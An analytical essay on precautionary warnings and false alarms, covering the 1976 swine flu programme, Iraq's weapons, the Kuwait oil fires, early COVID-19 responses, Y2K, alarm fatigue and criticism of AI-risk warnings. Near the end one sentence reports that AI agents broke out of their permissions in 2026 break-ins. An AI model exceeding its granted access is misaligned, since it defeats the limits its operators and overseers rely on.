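In January 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. His virus resembled the one believed to have caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 20 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair*, written for Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the following administration. Investigators found thirteen sick men at the camp and signs that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

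On 10 March 1976 a committee of experts met at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure aloud. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had turned a possibility into a certainty and assumed that the disease would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be are separate questions. If it had a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being as deadly as in 1918 if it did, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

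No laboratory test could yet show how deadly the virus was, but doctors could track whether it spread. By March they had found no cases among civilians near Fort Dix, at other army camps, or abroad, except in people who had had contact with pigs. Russell Alexander, a public health specialist on the committee, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, and according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

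The manufacturers had to decide quickly, because they grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had about two weeks to secure supplies. Injecting people had no such deadline, but Sencer presented making and using the vaccine as a single decision. His staff had argued that a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, and that air travellers could spread the disease across the country before then.

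President Gerald Ford approved the plan, and vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors found only one new case that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also found that vaccinated people were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Early estimates put the risk at about one case per 105,000 vaccinations and one death per 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a similar figure, about ten extra cases per million. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* reports that about 450 people developed the syndrome after vaccination.

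Sencer, whom Califano replaced, later defended the programme with a colleague who had helped to run it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, give its direct cost as 137 million dollars and argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, and vaccinating about a fifth of the population would have saved 7,500 of them. The vaccine killed about one in 2 million recipients, or about 20 people. Counting only deaths, the programme was worth starting if the chance of a pandemic was above 20 in 7,500, or about 1 in 375. Including the direct cost, at 5 million dollars a life, raises the threshold to about 1 in 160. Even the lowest of the experts' private estimates, 2 per cent, was three times this higher threshold.

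The programme may still have been worse than the alternative Alexander had in mind. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the vaccine in the spring but begun vaccinating people only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Waiting would have led to some deaths in the first weeks of a real pandemic. But Alexander expected people to cooperate much more readily once they could see the disease coming, and in the actual programme four-fifths of the population went without the vaccine.

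The officials also had no agreed way to lower their estimate as the months passed without an outbreak. In July Ford was still hearing, as he had in March, that a pandemic was possible with unknown probability. The General Accounting Office, or GAO, which audits the federal government, recommended in 1977 that health officials set points for formal reassessment whenever they must act on very limited data. Neustadt and Fineberg add that a reassessment is of little use unless people first write down their assumptions and what evidence would make them change course.

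### The invasion of Iraq

The warning about Iraq led to a far more destructive precaution. In October 2002 President George W. Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that America "cannot wait for the final proof", which could come as a mushroom cloud. He claimed that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it produced, bought or stole a lump of highly enriched uranium slightly larger than a softball (UPI, 2002). He also said that Iraq was rebuilding old nuclear sites and had tried to buy materials for enriching uranium, and inspectors could check both of these claims.

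The journalist Ron Suskind later reported a more general form of the argument in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was discussing the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind thought this reasoning also shaped policy on Iraq.

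A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack justifies some precautions, but a government that treats 1 per cent as 100 per cent can no longer tell which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost 5 trillion dollars. Inspections that cost 1 billion and halve the risk are worth having if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,500. An invasion that costs 800 billion and removes the risk is worth it only if the chance is above 16 per cent, even before counting the deaths it would cause. At 1 per cent, the government should pay for the inspections and reject the invasion.

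Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the end of February they had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice at about 350 sites, and Iraq had nearly always let them in promptly, according to a United Nations document published by the news site Scoop. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reports that in January the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If Iraq kept cooperating, he expected to be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months that there was no such programme.

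On 7 March he again reported that his inspectors had found no plausible sign of such a programme, and no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, according to a United Nations summary. RFE/RL reported that he also rejected American claims about aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his remaining work would take months rather than years. The nuclear inspectors left on 17 March, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*, and the invasion began within days.

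Supporters of the war replied that Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only under threat of invasion, and that the United States could not keep an army waiting indefinitely. They also argued that inspectors could never prove Iraq had no chemical weapons hidden anywhere. But the warning of a mushroom cloud depended on the nuclear claim, which was the easiest to check because enriching uranium takes large and distinctive equipment. The inspectors had already done much of the checking and expected to finish within months.

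In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government had sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume some of this work if sanctions ended. By the time American troops withdrew in 2011, nearly 4,500 of them had died, and the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence. The Congressional Research Service later put the cost to the American government at about 815 billion dollars. Some people supported the war for reasons that didn't depend on Iraq having weapons, such as removing a tyrant. But as a precaution against a nuclear attack from Iraq, the war was a response to a false alarm, and it did enormous harm.

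### The burning oil wells of Kuwait

Carl Sagan used nuclear war as his example of a catastrophe that nobody could test beforehand, but in 1991 the Gulf War provided a partial test of its predicted effects on the climate. According to the theory of nuclear winter, sunlight heats the black smoke from burning cities, which makes it rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There it blocks sunlight for months or years and ruins harvests. When Iraq occupied Kuwait, people feared that its army would set fire to the oil wells. In January 1991 Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia.

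On the television programme *Nightline*, the atmospheric physicist Fred Singer disagreed. He expected the smoke to rise only about 3,000 feet and rain to wash it out within days. Scientists could calculate the heat of the fires and model the smoke beforehand, but they could measure how high it rose only once the wells were burning.

The American-led coalition went to war anyway, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. While the wells were still burning, Keith Browning and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the main effects on the weather would be regional, and that any change to the Asian monsoon would probably be no larger than its natural variation. Their predictions were right. The smoke often rose well above Singer's 3,000 feet, but very little of it reached the stratosphere. Sagan later wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* that temperatures had fallen by 4 to 6 degrees Celsius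 over the Persian Gulf and that Asia had been spared, and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty of his calculations enough.

This false alarm did very little harm, because it didn't stop the war or lead governments to spend much on protecting Asian farmers. It mainly damaged the reputation of the nuclear winter theory. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* counts the missing smoke as one of two failed tests of the theory. The other is a group of Canadian wildfires in 2017, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but dispersed faster than the models predicted.

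The evidence from the wildfires is more mixed than the essay suggests. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that sunlight had heated the soot and lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, much as the theory requires. But the smoke lasted for about 40 per cent less time than a standard model predicted.

The oil fires are also an imperfect substitute for burning cities, because they were hundreds of separate fires, while a burning city might produce one vast column of hot air. The result should have lowered people's confidence that any large amount of black smoke will rise into the stratosphere, but it didn't rule out that smoke from a firestorm would. Even so, the fires show that researchers can sometimes test one step of a catastrophe when they can't safely test the whole.

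### Better data or immediate precaution in 2020

On 26 January 2020, when the world had about 2,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb published a short note calling for immediate limits on travel. They argued that early estimates of how fast a new disease spreads tend to be too low, and that such a disease can do almost unlimited damage in a closely connected world. Restricting movement early would do some harm, but they thought that failing to do so could do far more.

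John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for criticizing weak medical research, warned instead of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" in an article for the news site STAT on 17 March. Governments were closing schools and businesses without knowing how many people had caught the virus, so they couldn't tell what share of infected people it killed. He thought that share might be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus. He also described a worst case of 40 million deaths worldwide, though he said he did not believe in it.

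Governments could have checked both the infection rate and the death rate by testing random samples of the population, as Ioannidis asked, and Britain began a large survey of this kind in late April. But testing was difficult. That month Ioannidis and colleagues tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 tested positive. They concluded that infections were at least 50 times as common as the official count. Critics replied that the test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to lack the antibodies, and that this was too few samples to rule out that most of the 50 positives were false.

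Waiting for data was also dangerous because the disease was spreading fast. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. The American death toll passed 10,000 on 6 April, less than three weeks after the article appeared, and eventually exceeded a million. Ioannidis's 0.3 per cent was a reasonable guess for the death rate. His estimate of total deaths was so low mainly because he assumed, without evidence, that only 1 per cent of people would catch the virus.

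Most Western governments did not follow either piece of advice in time. They restricted travel little in January, did not survey their populations in February, and imposed much harsher measures in March. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2020. It also had the advantage of being an island, so we can't credit early action alone. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The measures against it kept children out of school, in some places for more than a year, and contributed to a deep recession.

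The two sides later argued in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner wrote that forecasts of the pandemic had largely failed because of poor data, wrong assumptions and models that were too sensitive to small changes. Their examples included forecasts that greatly overestimated how many hospital beds would be needed, and they feared that exaggerated forecasts had led to harmful decisions.

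Taleb, Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo answered that nobody should have judged the danger by single-number forecasts. The death tolls of past pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. We can learn little about the next pandemic from an average of such data, and a forecast that proves too high is no evidence that the precaution was wrong. Where survival is at stake, they wanted evidence that there is no harm before anyone relaxes precautions.

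Taleb and his colleagues had the better argument about the decision in January, since limits on travel did little harm compared with what a pandemic might do. But the fat-tail argument doesn't settle whether a government should keep its schools closed for a second year. That decision depends on how dangerous the virus is to children and how much they spread it, which is the sort of data Ioannidis wanted. A government could have imposed precautions in January and begun its surveys the same week.

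### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it may look as though there was never any danger. The standard example is the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent years correcting their software, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

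In *Apocalypse Not Now*, published by Project Syndicate, the physicist Tony Rothman calls the Y2K scare a con, or at least a serious mistake, and puts its cost to the United States at $300 billion. In 1999, the US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion. Others reply that programmers prevented a disaster and got no thanks for it. The quiet New Year can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect it.

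Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is more informative, because the two sides make different predictions about the second group.

| | Those who prepared | Those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real and the repairs worked | Few failures | Many failures |
| The danger was exaggerated | Few failures | Few failures |
| The danger was real but the repairs were useless | Many failures | Many failures |

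The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that many countries and small businesses that had done little about the Y2K bug also suffered few serious failures. This is evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it is weaker than it looks because many of the unprepared relied less on computers. They also benefited from other people's repairs, since a software company that fixed its product sent the same version to customers who had never worried about the bug. A fairer comparison would match similar organisations that used similar old software and count small failures that never made the news.

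At least one unrepaired fault did serious harm. In early 2000 a computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women because of the date change. More than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results before anyone noticed the fault several months later.

Engineers could also test the warning more directly by copying a system, setting the copy's clock to 31 December 1999 and watching what happened at midnight. Any organisation could find out, before spending much money, whether its own computers would fail. The warning was therefore testable in practice as well as in principle, and an owner who paid for repairs without running the test had less excuse than Sencer, who had no way to test in advance how severe a pandemic would be.

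### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A false alarm may also do harm later, if people ignore the next warning. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelling the threat. They were less afraid when he threatened them again.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people where recent warnings had more often been false. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate between areas (one standard deviation) went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, however, asked residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996. Many turned out not to have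 needed the evacuation for the first, but few gave this as a reason for staying at home during the second.

A more recent study makes the tornado result harder to explain. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. They found that people had little idea how often their local warnings were false, and that the true rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. But people may misreport what they do in an emergency, and deaths are much easier to count. False alarms probably make people less likely to heed warnings in some settings, though the effect is probably small in many. It may depend on whether officials explain why they gave the warning and what they would do differently.

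Even a small effect matters if the threshold for acting is very low. An agency that acts on warnings with a probability just above 1 per cent will raise about 99 false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm makes people 1 per cent less likely to respond to the next warning, only about 37 per cent of those who would have responded at first will still do so when the danger is real. An agency that needs the public's cooperation should therefore count this loss as part of *F*. The loss is much smaller for precautions that people hardly notice, such as extra laboratory testing.

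Nobody knows whether the 1976 programme had this effect. It gave swine flu a bad name, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought it might also have introduced millions of people to flu vaccines. They worried more about the health agencies' standing with doctors, journalists and politicians. In 1978 some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal for routine flu vaccination because it came from the same people as the swine flu programme.

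### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

The columnist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. He may be right about public opinion, but how much those releases count as evidence against the danger depends on what the warnings implied. If each new system had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of twenty safe releases in a row would be only about 1 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of twenty safe releases would be about 82 per cent, so they should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who fears only systems far more capable than today's would expect every release so far to be safe.

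The best-known examples don't support critics' frequent accusation that particular people made false predictions of AI catastrophe. The open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause for six months gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said in 2023 that machines might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news, rather than extinction. When someone asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed, nobody supplied one, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic to the warnings.

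This defence is again open to Barnett's complaint, since people earn little credit for having no failed predictions if they made few that could fail. Some of those who are worried say that others may fairly accuse them of a false alarm if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

Critics have a better case against some of the proposed rules. In 2023 one think tank proposed strict controls, including outside audits, for models it thought might threaten humanity. It set the threshold at a level of computing power that developers had already exceeded in models people were using without disaster. Proposing regulation implies that the risk justifies the cost, even if it doesn't amount to predicting catastrophe. If a government had adopted the rule, developers would have paid for precautions against models that turned out to be fairly harmless.

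Rothman suggests that people who predict disaster should answer for their predictions, or at least forfeit a bottle of champagne. It seems fair to ask the same of people who offer reassurance, including anyone who said that AI agents would stay within their permissions, which the break-ins of 2026 showed to be wrong.

### Why these cases give no rate of error

Three of the four decisions involved false alarms, and in the fourth many governments responded too late. This proportion does not show how often warnings are false, because the cases were chosen to show different relations between a warning and a test. People also remember these cases because they ended badly or embarrassingly. Few would remember the swine flu programme if Sencer had stored the vaccine and thrown it away a year later. A selection of asbestos, *Challenger* and two other ignored warnings would have suggested that warnings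 are rarely false.

*Palladium* has a longer list, which includes bombing, fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines and pollution. People since the First World War have expected these to destroy civilisation, but it has survived. In 1932, for example, the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. By the essay's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier.

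The list is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that civilisation is about to end. But nobody could write such an essay if one of those claims had come true, so every such list will contain only failures. The list also includes dangers that people dealt with. *Palladium* itself credits cleaner air to filters that most wealthy countries made compulsory, and notes that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those warnings may be more like the Y2K warnings than Baldwin's.

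A false alarm is not always a mistake, since about 95 in 100 of the disasters to which well-calibrated advisers give a 5 per cent chance will never happen. Calculating an error rate would require recording warnings of a given kind, with their probabilities, before anyone knows which will come true. Weather forecasters do this for tornadoes, but nobody has kept such a record for warnings about new technologies.
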